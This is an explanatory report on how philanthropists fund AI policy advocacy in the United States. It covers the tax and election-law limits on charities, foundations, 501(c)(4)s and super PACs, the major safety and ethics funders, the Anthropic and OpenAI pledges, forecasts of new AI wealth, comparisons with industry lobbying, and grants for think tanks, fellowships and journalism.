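# Philanthropic funding of AI policy advocacy in the United States and how much it can absorb

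## What is AI policy advocacy, and what may a donor legally pay for?

AI policy advocacy is work meant to change what governments do about artificial intelligence. It includes lobbying legislators, running public campaigns, building coalitions and pressing agencies over their regulations. Research alone does not count, though advocates rely on it heavily. In the United States, AI companies pay for a great deal of this work on their own behalf. Foundations and wealthy individuals pay for much of the rest through charities, social welfare organisations and political committees. Tax and election law set very different rules for these types of organisation, so what a gift may legally fund depends largely on which type receives it.

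Lobbying is only one part of advocacy. The Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *Advocacy Brief* (2022) describes lobbying as taking a position for or against specific legislation, whereas a public awareness campaign that names no bill is broader advocacy. The definition in tax law is nearly the same. The Internal Revenue Service, or IRS (2004), explained in a letter to a charity that "lobbying" means trying to influence a legislative body, and that the limits on it do not apply to contact with executive branch officials about regulations. A charity that urges the Commerce Department to require testing of AI models is therefore not lobbying. Nonpartisan analysis and technical advice to a legislature can also fall outside the definition.

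### From an idea to an enforced law

A law on AI usually begins as a proposal in a paper or memo. Someone drafts it as a bill, and a legislator agrees to sponsor it. Committees amend the bill or let it die, both chambers vote, and a president or governor signs or vetoes it. If it becomes law, an agency has to write the detailed rules and find the companies that break them, and a court may strike the law down.

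Donors can pay for work at any of these steps. A think tank may supply the proposal, a fellowship may place a technically trained aide in the sponsor's office, and a lobbying group may seek the last few votes. But the steps depend on one another, because even a well-drafted bill can't become law without a sponsor, and a statute has little effect if no agency enforces it.

Most AI policy advocacy concerns two disputes. The first is whether companies that build advanced AI should have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or submit to outside audits. The second is whether the federal government or the states should set those duties. Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can use it to replace many state rules with one national standard, or to remove the state rules and put little in their place, so pre-emption can either strengthen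 or weaken regulation.

A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward in June 2026 combined the two disputes. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into statute (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Advocates who wanted federal audits had to decide whether to accept three years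 without new state protections in exchange.

The dispute over federal pre-emption of state AI laws was still unsettled at the end of the year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard.

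### The legal vehicles

A 501(c)(3) is a charity and a 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organisation, both named after sections of the tax code. A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) funded by one or a few donors, and it faces stricter legal rules than a public charity, which has wider support. A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to give to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

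| Vehicle | Lobbying | Election campaigns | Does the donor get a tax deduction? | Cap on one person's gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Yes, within limits | No | Yes | None |
| Private foundation | No | No | Yes | None |
| Donor-advised fund | Grants for charitable purposes only | No | Yes, on paying in | None |
| Social welfare organisation, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Yes, but not as its primary activity | No | None |
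| PAC that gives to candidates | Not its purpose | Yes | No | $5,000 a year |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Yes, independently of candidates | No | None |
| Candidate's campaign | Not its purpose | Yes | No | $3,500 per election |

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) lists the caps in *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). A primary and a general election count separately, so one person could give a candidate up to $7,000 over the cycle (Inside Political Law, 2025). These direct contributions are called hard money. That cycle ended on November 3, 2026, and the FEC adjusts the candidate limit for inflation in odd-numbered years, so a new figure is due in 2027. Super PACs may also take unlimited money from corporations. A philanthropist and an AI company can therefore use the same kind of committee, and sometimes the same one, which is one reason to check who gave the money before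 calling a campaign philanthropic.

Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy to non-profits, points out that an individual can give to several of these vehicles without setting up anything new. A family whose money is already in a foundation has fewer choices.

### How much a charity may lobby

Charities may not take part in election campaigns, but they can lobby more than many donors think. By default, lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The statute does not define "substantial", but MultiState, a government relations firm, reports that court precedent is usually read to mean that lobbying must stay under 5% of activities. Most charities can replace this test with a fixed spending ceiling by filing a one-page form, a choice known as the 501(h) election after the section of the tax code.

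The ceiling depends on the charity's "exempt purpose expenditures", which the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* defines as everything it pays out in a year except investment management, unrelated businesses and certain fundraising costs. The calculation below applies the rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* to a charity with $5 million of such spending.

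| Slice of spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $3,500,000 | 5% | $175,000 |
| Total: $5,000,000 | 8% overall | $400,000 |

Under this test, the lobbying limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. A charity with a $50 million budget has the same limit, equal to 2% of its spending. If a donor doubles a large charity's budget, the added money can fund more research and public education, but it doesn't increase the amount the charity may spend on lobbying.

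Grassroots lobbying, which means asking the public to press legislators about a specific bill, is limited to a quarter of the overall lobbying allowance, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). The $5 million charity could therefore spend up to $100,000 on advertisements telling voters to call their senators about an AI bill, and could use the other $300,000 only for direct lobbying. General advertisements about the risks of AI that don't refer to a bill would not count against either limit.

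Exceeding the ceiling in a single year triggers a 25% tax on the excess, so the same charity would owe $25,000 if it spent $500,000 on lobbying. A charity risks losing its tax exemption only if its lobbying is excessive over a four-year period.

### How foundation money reaches groups that lobby

A private foundation cannot make the 501(h) election. It owes an excise tax on anything it spends to influence legislation or the outcome of an election, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. Foundations generally treat this tax as a ban, but they still have two legal ways to support charities that lobby.

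The simpler one is a general support grant, which does not restrict how the charity uses the money. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, the foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying, as long as the foundation did not earmark it for that purpose. Earmarking requires an oral or written agreement, so knowing that a grantee lobbies does not count.

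A foundation may also fund a specific project that includes lobbying, provided it gives no more than the project's non-lobbying budget. If a charity plans a $1 million project on AI audits and budgets $200,000 of it for lobbying, a foundation may give up to $800,000. The IRS's *Specific project grants* applies this test to each foundation's own grants, and the 2004 letter confirms that a foundation need not consider where the rest of the money comes from. Two foundations could therefore give $500,000 each and cover the entire project, including the lobbying, without either owing tax. Each foundation needs a signed budget that it has no reason to doubt. If the charity overspends on lobbying in the first year, the foundation owes no tax on that year's grant, but it then has reason to distrust the next budget.

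Many funders do not use this latitude. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) reports that they often forbid lobbying in project grants, which protects the foundation but makes the grantee's work harder. Part of the shortage of lobbying money therefore comes from foundations' caution and would ease if they rewrote their grant agreements.

When a foundation makes a grant to a 501(c)(4), it must exercise "expenditure responsibility", which the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* explains. Before paying, the foundation must look into the organisation's history and managers. An officer of the grantee must then sign a commitment to spend the grant only on its stated purpose, repay anything misspent, keep records open to the foundation and report every year. The foundation must also report the grant to the IRS. Missing any one of the basic requirements makes the grant taxable. The signed commitment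 also rules out using the money for lobbying or elections, so a foundation can fund a 501(c)(4)'s research or public education, but not the unlimited lobbying for which most donors would choose a 501(c)(4).

Donor-advised funds carry similar restrictions. A donor pays into an account at a public charity, known as the sponsor, and takes the deduction at once. According to the IRS, the sponsor then has legal control of the money and the donor only advises on grants. Grants must serve charitable purposes, and payments to organisations that are not charities require expenditure responsibility. A sponsor that breaks these rules owes a 20% penalty, according to Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*. The Treasury proposed more detailed regulations in 2023 but had not finalised them as of May 2026, according to Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*. Sponsors' policies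 on lobbying vary, so a donor who may want to fund it later should ask before paying in.

### What a 501(c)(4) adds

A social welfare organisation may make lobbying its primary activity, the IRS confirms, provided the legislation relates to its purposes. It may also work for or against candidates, as long as that is not its primary activity. It need not publicly name its donors in most cases, whereas PACs and super PACs must. For a donor the main drawback is tax: the gift earns no deduction. (Whether these organisations are short of money is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

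The cost of losing the deduction is easy to calculate for a cash gift. Suppose a donor with $5 million of adjusted gross income in 2026 gives $1 million to a public charity. Kraschel and York explain in *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* that two new rules reduce the deduction. Donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and taxpayers in the top bracket save at most 35 cents per dollar deducted.

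- Gift with no deduction: 0.5% × $5,000,000 = $25,000
- Deductible gift: $1,000,000 − $25,000 = $975,000
- Federal tax saved: 35% × $975,000 = $341,250
- Cost to the donor: $1,000,000 − $341,250 = $658,750

The statute cuts the deduction by 2/37 and then applies the ordinary 37% rate, which is equivalent to applying a 35% rate to the full deduction. *Giving With Limits*, a guide from the law firm Fredrikson, also applies the rules in this order. The gift is also well below the cap on deductible cash gifts, which is 60% of income.

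A gift of $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) therefore costs this donor the same as a $1 million gift to a charity. The 501(c)(4) has to achieve about one and a half times as much per dollar to be the better choice. State income tax would usually raise that multiple. If the donor's charitable giving for the year came to $25,000 or less, none of it would be deductible, and both kinds of gift would cost the same.

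### When the gift is stock

Much of the new money in AI consists of shares that cost their owners very little. A high earner who sells $1 million of such shares owes federal tax of 23.8% on the gain and keeps about $762,000. If the owner donates the shares instead, the tax depends on who receives them. Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016) explains that a donor who gives shares to a charity or a 501(c)(4) owes no tax on the gain. A gift of shares to a super PAC counts as a sale, so the donor owes the tax. Only the gift to a charity is also deductible, generally at full market value if the donor has held the shares for more than a year.

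A donor who gives $1 million of these shares to a charity gives up $762,000 of after-tax value but saves $341,250 through the deduction, for a net cost of $420,750. Each dollar of shares given to a 501(c)(4) costs the donor 76.2 cents, so for the same net cost the donor could give it about $552,000 of shares ($420,750 divided by 0.762).

| Recipient | Equal-cost gift in cash | Equal-cost gift in low-cost shares |
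|---|---|---|
| Public charity | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 501(c)(4) | $658,750 | about $552,000 |
| Super PAC | $658,750 | about $421,000 |

Using stock instead of cash lowers the donor's cost of a 501(c)(4) gift, but it widens the charity's advantage because the same deduction offsets a smaller cost. The stock figures assume that the donor would otherwise have sold the shares. A donor who would have held them until death, when the gain generally escapes income tax, gives up their full market value, so the equal-cost gift to a 501(c)(4) is again $658,750.

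The exemption can be worth a great deal. Barre Seid, a Chicago businessman, gave his company to the Marble Freedom Trust, a conservative 501(c)(4), which sold the stock for more than $1.6 billion. Rosenthal estimates in *Congress Could End Tax Breaks for Gifts to Non-Profits with Political Agendas* that the tax would have been nearly $400 million if Seid had sold the stock first. A 501(c)(4) that sells donated shares and spends on elections in the same year may owe tax on the gain, so Arnold & Porter recommends selling the shares the year before the election spending.

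These comparisons don't help a donor whose money is already in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, because that donor has taken the deduction and cannot later move the money to unrestricted lobbying. Someone about to sell AI shares therefore has to think about giving vehicles before knowing which bills will matter.

### Three meanings of "absorb"

People who ask how much money AI policy advocacy can absorb may mean any of three things, and the answers can differ by a large factor.

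People who ask how much AI policy advocacy can absorb may mean how much organisations could spend at all. The law sets a fairly firm limit on lobbying by charities, at most $1 million a year for each one that uses the 501(h) ceiling. 501(c)(4)s and super PACs have no such limit. A super PAC can spend almost any sum on television advertising within weeks, so in this sense advocacy can absorb almost unlimited money once donors accept the tax cost.

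Funders more often mean how much money organisations could use well enough to justify giving it. A grantmaker, the person who finds and investigates grants for a donor, usually sets a bar at the return the money would bring in its next best use. An organisation has room for more funding as long as its marginal return, what the next dollar achieves, stays above that bar. Its average return can mislead, because a lobbying group that spent its first $2 million on an excellent team may have no comparable use for its tenth million.

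A third meaning concerns whether more money would do harm. A large campaign may provoke counter-spending by opponents, or it may make a safety bill look like a billionaire's project and lose it votes. A donor who looks at one grant at a time can miss this harm, because it may fall on other groups working for the same bill. A field might have room for another $100 million by a grantmaker's usual standards and still be worse off if it all came in one election year from a few people with AI fortunes.

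## Who pays for it, and how much more money is coming?

Donors to AI policy advocacy disagree about what governments should do. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* distinguishes two philanthropic communities. One worries mainly about catastrophes, such as biological weapons built with AI or systems that escape human control. The other, which grew out of AI ethics, worries about bias, transparency, inequality and power. Other donors, many of them in the AI industry, want governments to regulate lightly.

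### Funders focused on extreme risks

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. A digest of AI safety funders from summer 2026 gives these estimates:

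| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Main interests within AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | A broad mix of technical and policy work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Depends partly on the donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
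| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Reducing extinction risk, including by restricting AI |
| Total | $525 million | $1.73 billion | |

These are best guesses that cover all AI safety work, including a lot of technical research. Some money may be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through one another.

The figures for 2026 are especially uncertain. A running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the digest doubles that increase to estimate the full year. If a few very large gifts arrived in the spring, the estimate is too high.

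Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the March letter that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", and that staff might instead help create organisations that could use far more money in 2027 and 2028. By late July he sounded more optimistic about growth, saying at a public discussion that "we might grow a lot" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Even if Coefficient gave only as much as it did in 2025, the five funders would give about $1.13 billion in 2026, more than twice their 2025 total.

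The share of this that pays for policy work is harder to establish. The best clue is Coefficient's spending on technical safety research, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figure from the digest's $400 million leaves about $243 million, or 61%. That remainder also covers training programmes, academic research on governance and general support for the field, so advocacy's share is probably a good deal smaller. But the digest relies on public information and would miss many gifts that individuals make privately to 501(c)(4)s.

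The other funders' descriptions of their work suggest what the policy money buys. Longview runs a public fund whose policy grantees train people for government work and organise discussions of AI and arms control. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, most of which would need legislation. Coefficient expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026 and was hiring for US policy roles in Washington that summer.

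### Funders focused on workers, schools and communities

Ten foundations support a coalition called Humanity AI, which plans to give $500 million over five years. Humanity AI (2026) lists the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard and Mozilla foundations among its founding partners, along with Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. At an average of $100 million a year, the coalition would give more than any funder in the table gave in 2025, except Coefficient.

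The coalition's aims differ from Coefficient's. It supports work on education, jobs, security and culture, and it wants the people who live with AI's consequences to help set the agenda. In September 2026 it invited non-profits to apply for $10 million in grants for community-led projects. Applicants could propose to influence how AI is governed, to build AI tools on a community's own terms or to challenge harmful uses. Only some of those projects would be advocacy, so the $500 million overstates the coalition's policy budget, just as the safety totals overstate safety funders' spending on policy. As private foundations, Ford and MacArthur also may not earmark grants for lobbying.

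Omidyar Network has used a wider range of methods than most funders. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that it supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. It also bought a stake in Anthropic, with the stated goal of maintaining the company's ethical commitments. Omidyar's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, argues that a philanthropy can be effective with much less money than the companies have if it fills the right gaps. But the Chronicle found that only a tiny share of philanthropy went to governing technology.

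The OpenAI Foundation also awarded $50 million to 163 non-profits in October 2026, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The recipients include legal aid offices, arts centres and local newsrooms that want to explore how AI could help their work. Although the fund has AI in its name, very little of this money goes to policy advocacy.

### Donors who favour light regulation

Supporters of light regulation argue that conflicting state rules would burden American developers and slow a valuable technology. Most of the visible money on this side comes from companies, executives and investors, and much of it goes to elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs, backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

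Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. The donors include venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The total includes money for both sides of the dispute over AI regulation, so it does not measure support for light regulation. Anthropic, whose political giving is part of the total, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

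Some non-profits argue for light regulation too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites the Abundance Institute as an example of an industry-friendly group. Philanthropic support for such groups is hard to total, because a 501(c)(4) rarely has to name its donors and a foundation with a general interest in free markets may not label a grant as AI policy.

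Gifts from wealthy executives are also hard to classify. If Brockman gives his own money to a super PAC, it isn't a company contribution, but he has a large financial interest in the outcome. The same is true of an Anthropic founder who gives shares to a group that favours safety rules. The labels "philanthropic" and "company" show only whose money it was, so a reader has to judge the motive separately.

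### The new Anthropic money

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $87.64 on November 23.

Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised a large part of the company to good causes. The table shows the value of these promises at the $83 issue price, based on estimates Canelakes collects.

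| Pool of shares | Value at $83 | Where the shares come from | Could it pay for lobbying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Seven co-founders | Yes, if they give outside charities |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company | No, Anthropic has ruled this out |
| Employee giving and match | $66 billion | About $20 billion from staff, $46 billion from the company | Only within charity limits, if it goes to charities |
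| Total | $248 billion | | |

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Their stated reasons are not specific to AI policy. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A founder with that concern might give more to reducing poverty or helping displaced workers than to groups that write AI bills.

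About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching programme. The company adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share that a newer employee pledges. A longer-serving employee's pledge of $1 million in stock therefore becomes $4 million for charity. The company contributes about 70% of the programme's total value.

Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to non-profits or give money directly to groups of people. Anthropic also promises that none of the fund's Anthropic shares will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. Grants for policy research still seem possible.

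The amount that could pay for unrestricted lobbying is therefore far smaller than the headline figure. It consists mainly of the founders' pledge, plus any shares that employees keep outside the matching programme. If the founders first put their shares into foundations or donor-advised funds, they will also give up most of their freedom to spend the money on lobbying.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

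The OpenAI Foundation has a larger endowment than any other US charity. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of the stake.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since accelerated. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a New York Times report, says the foundation made $1 billion in new commitments over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars of that. It is uncertain how much will reach policy groups, because the foundation lists curing diseases among its first programmes and describes its work on AI risks as support for "practical technical solutions".

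### The $37 billion estimate

The most widely discussed forecast of the coming money is by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. The lower figure comes from this calculation:

- OpenAI Foundation: 26% × $850 billion = about $220 billion
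- Anthropic's founders: 13% × $900 billion × 80% = about $90 billion
- Anthropic's employees, with the match: about $60 billion
- Total: about $370 billion
- Spending of 10% a year: about $37 billion

For the upper figure, Ransohoff assumes that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15% a year because they are worried about the transition to advanced AI. That comes to about $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds down to $100 billion. US charitable giving is about $600 billion a year, so the range would add 6% to 17%.

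The November listing raises the lower estimate, but by less than Anthropic's share price might suggest. The company is worth about two-thirds more than Ransohoff assumed, but the founders' pledge is only about a quarter larger, because a pledge of $112 billion implies that they own about 9% of the company, not 13%. The pool is about $468 billion if we use the listing values for the founders and employees, add the Public Benefit Fund and keep Ransohoff's figure for OpenAI. At 10% a year, donors would give about $47 billion.

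The weakest assumption is the 10% annual payout rate. Ransohoff chose it because foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds pay out 20–25%. At that rate, the OpenAI Foundation, the largest single component of the forecast, would spend $22 billion a year. Its recent commitments are running at about $1.5 billion a year, roughly one-fifteenth of that amount, though it is a young institution and may speed up a great deal.

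The estimate also doesn't predict how much AI policy will receive. One percent of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, more than all of Coefficient's non-technical AI giving in 2025. A tenth of 1% would be $37 million, which a few large organisations could spend. A small change in donors' interests therefore matters more to this field than the difference between Ransohoff's lower and upper figures.

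*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, is sceptical of the whole forecast. It recalls similar excitement over the Giving Pledge, the billions in donor-advised funds and the novelist MacKenzie Scott's donations, and predicts that the new wealth will not be "as transformative as you think". Ransohoff also concedes that the companies could run into trouble and that donors could give much less than they intend.

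### Why the grants may come slowly, or not at all

Most Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders face restrictions for up to a year after the listing, although they may be able to release some shares after about 180 days. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable. Policy groups probably can't count on much money from these sources for the 2027 legislative sessions.

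The founders' pledge is not legally binding either. Anthropic's listing documents describe it as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Its value also depends on Anthropic's share price. When the shares fell 8.5% on November 20, the pledge lost about $11 billion in value.

Even sincere donors often take years to give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". In Fortune (2026), two advisers to wealthy technology donors call the results of the Giving Pledge, billionaires' promise to donate most of their fortunes, "underwhelming". David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to start with modest gifts or none, because they are busy and choosing what to support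 takes time. Experienced grantmakers are also scarce.

Donor-advised funds can add a further delay, because the law sets no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity. Ransohoff cites a high average payout, which suggests that many donors pass the money on fairly quickly, but some accounts could still pay out nothing for years.

There are reasons to expect this group to give money faster than earlier ones. Soskis thinks the sense of "extreme peril" and promise that comes with AI wealth should make donors act with more urgency. Someone who expects AI to transform society within a few years has little reason to build an endowment for the next century. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg also began large-scale giving around the time Facebook went public, when both were early in their careers. Adam Nash of Daffy, which runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic staff, believes AI workers are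 already giving, but his business benefits if they do, so the claim deserves some caution.

Non-profits fear a repeat of the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major funder of AI safety, and many groups lost grants they were relying on. Anthropic's wealth is based on a real product, and Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity non-profit, argues in Transformer that a fall in the company's value would not force charities to return donations, whereas the fraud at FTX did. A charity could still hire staff after receiving a pledge and then never get the money.

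AI policy also competes with the other causes these donors care about. Many of the donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good and whose members also support global health and animal welfare. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends health charities, to $1 billion in July 2026. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to handle far more money. A donor who wants a measurable result may well prefer a malaria programme to a lobbying campaign that could fail by one vote. Some AI watchdogs would also refuse the new money because taking it from the companies' staff could compromise their independence.

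### How industry lobbying compares

The newest federal disclosures cover July to September 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company.

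The AI developers are increasing their lobbying spending much faster than the older companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, about the same as in previous years.

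Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, made a broader count in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). It found that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter, or $80 million a year at that pace.

The $1.73 billion that the five safety funders might give in 2026 is more than 20 times the industry's $80 million in disclosed lobbying, but that ratio doesn't show how much each side spends on advocacy. The philanthropic total includes scientists' salaries, computing costs and other work with no direct connection to legislation. Lobbying disclosures mainly cover contact with federal officials and the preparation for it. They generally leave out advertising, think tank donations, public relations, election spending and most lobbying in state capitals,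 where legislators have passed many of the AI laws that companies dispute.

Company disclosures can also overstate spending on AI lobbying, because a company lists the subjects it lobbied on but reports one total for all of them. Meta's $5.9 million may cover taxes, privacy and children's safety as well as AI, and even the AI developers now lobby on antitrust.

A fairer comparison would be between federal lobbying by companies and by the groups that philanthropists fund. In that comparison, the legal limits on charities matter much more than how rich their donors are. Meta spent nearly six times as much on federal lobbying in three months as any charity using the 501(h) ceiling may spend on lobbying in a year. Philanthropists who want to match Meta would have to spread their money across many charities or give to 501(c)(4)s.

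## Does paying for research, fellowships and journalism change policy?

Research, fellowships and journalism usually don't legally count as lobbying, so foundations can fund them without running into the limits on lobbying by charities. They also affect policy less directly than lobbying does, because someone in government has to act on the work a donor paid for. Public records show that officials used such work in several cases, but rarely show what those officials would have done without it.

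### How each route is meant to work

Think tanks supply analysis that government offices lack the staff to produce. A senator's aide for AI often handles several other subjects and has little time to learn how chip factories work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* why it funded the launch of that think tank, known as CSET, in 2019. It expected demands for government action on AI to grow, and thought the results would depend on details nobody could foresee. So it paid for a team that could write reports and brief officials on whatever questions came up, and would also train people for policy jobs.

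Fellowships place experts directly in policy offices. Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors, reports in its assessment *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, where hiring is slow and pay is low. Horizon, a Washington non-profit, trains technical people for about ten weeks, mostly online and part-time. Fellows and host offices then interview each other, and Horizon pays those who find a match to work full-time for one or two years in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described these steps in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

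Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the fellowship's 2026 terms. A mid-level fellow receives a $130,000 salary, $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development, or $150,000 in all. At that rate, $10 million would support about 66 fellows for a year, not counting the cost of recruiting and training them.

Of the three, journalism affects policy least directly. A donor pays for a reporter, the reporter uncovers something, and officials or voters who read the story may press for a change. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains its fellows for three months and places them in newsrooms for nine. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review* among past hosts and gives salaries from $75,000 to $135,000.

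Donors also pay outside specialists whose work agencies can use directly. CAISI, the federal unit that tests advanced AI models, adopted a format for recording test results from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $63,000 grant to the coalition for a public dashboard of test results. The grant did not pay for the format that CAISI adopted.

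### The main grants

One donor network has paid for much of this work. The table lists grants from Open Philanthropy, under its old and new names, and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. RAND is a large research organisation that has advised the US government for decades.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Founding grant, over five years |
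| CSET | January and August 2021 | $46.9 million | General support |
| Horizon | 2022 | $2.9 million | First class of fellows |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Support as an independent non-profit |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology fellowships and research |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Work chosen by RAND's president |
| RAND | 2024 and 2025 | $5 million | Mainly policy training and research |
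| Tarbell Center | 2022 to 2026 | $23.1 million | Fellowships and grants for reporters |
| Total | | about $161 million | |

The CSET figures match the think tank's own account. CSET put its funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. By the time of the last large grant, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. The Tarbell figure comes from Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants.

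Other think tanks also received support. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about a report on technological risk that former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). People also moved between these organisations. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and been an affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then at Oxford.

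Newer grants for policy research are often much smaller than CSET's. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for research, training and other work on AI governance. Funders disagree about how much money should go to research and how much to advocacy.

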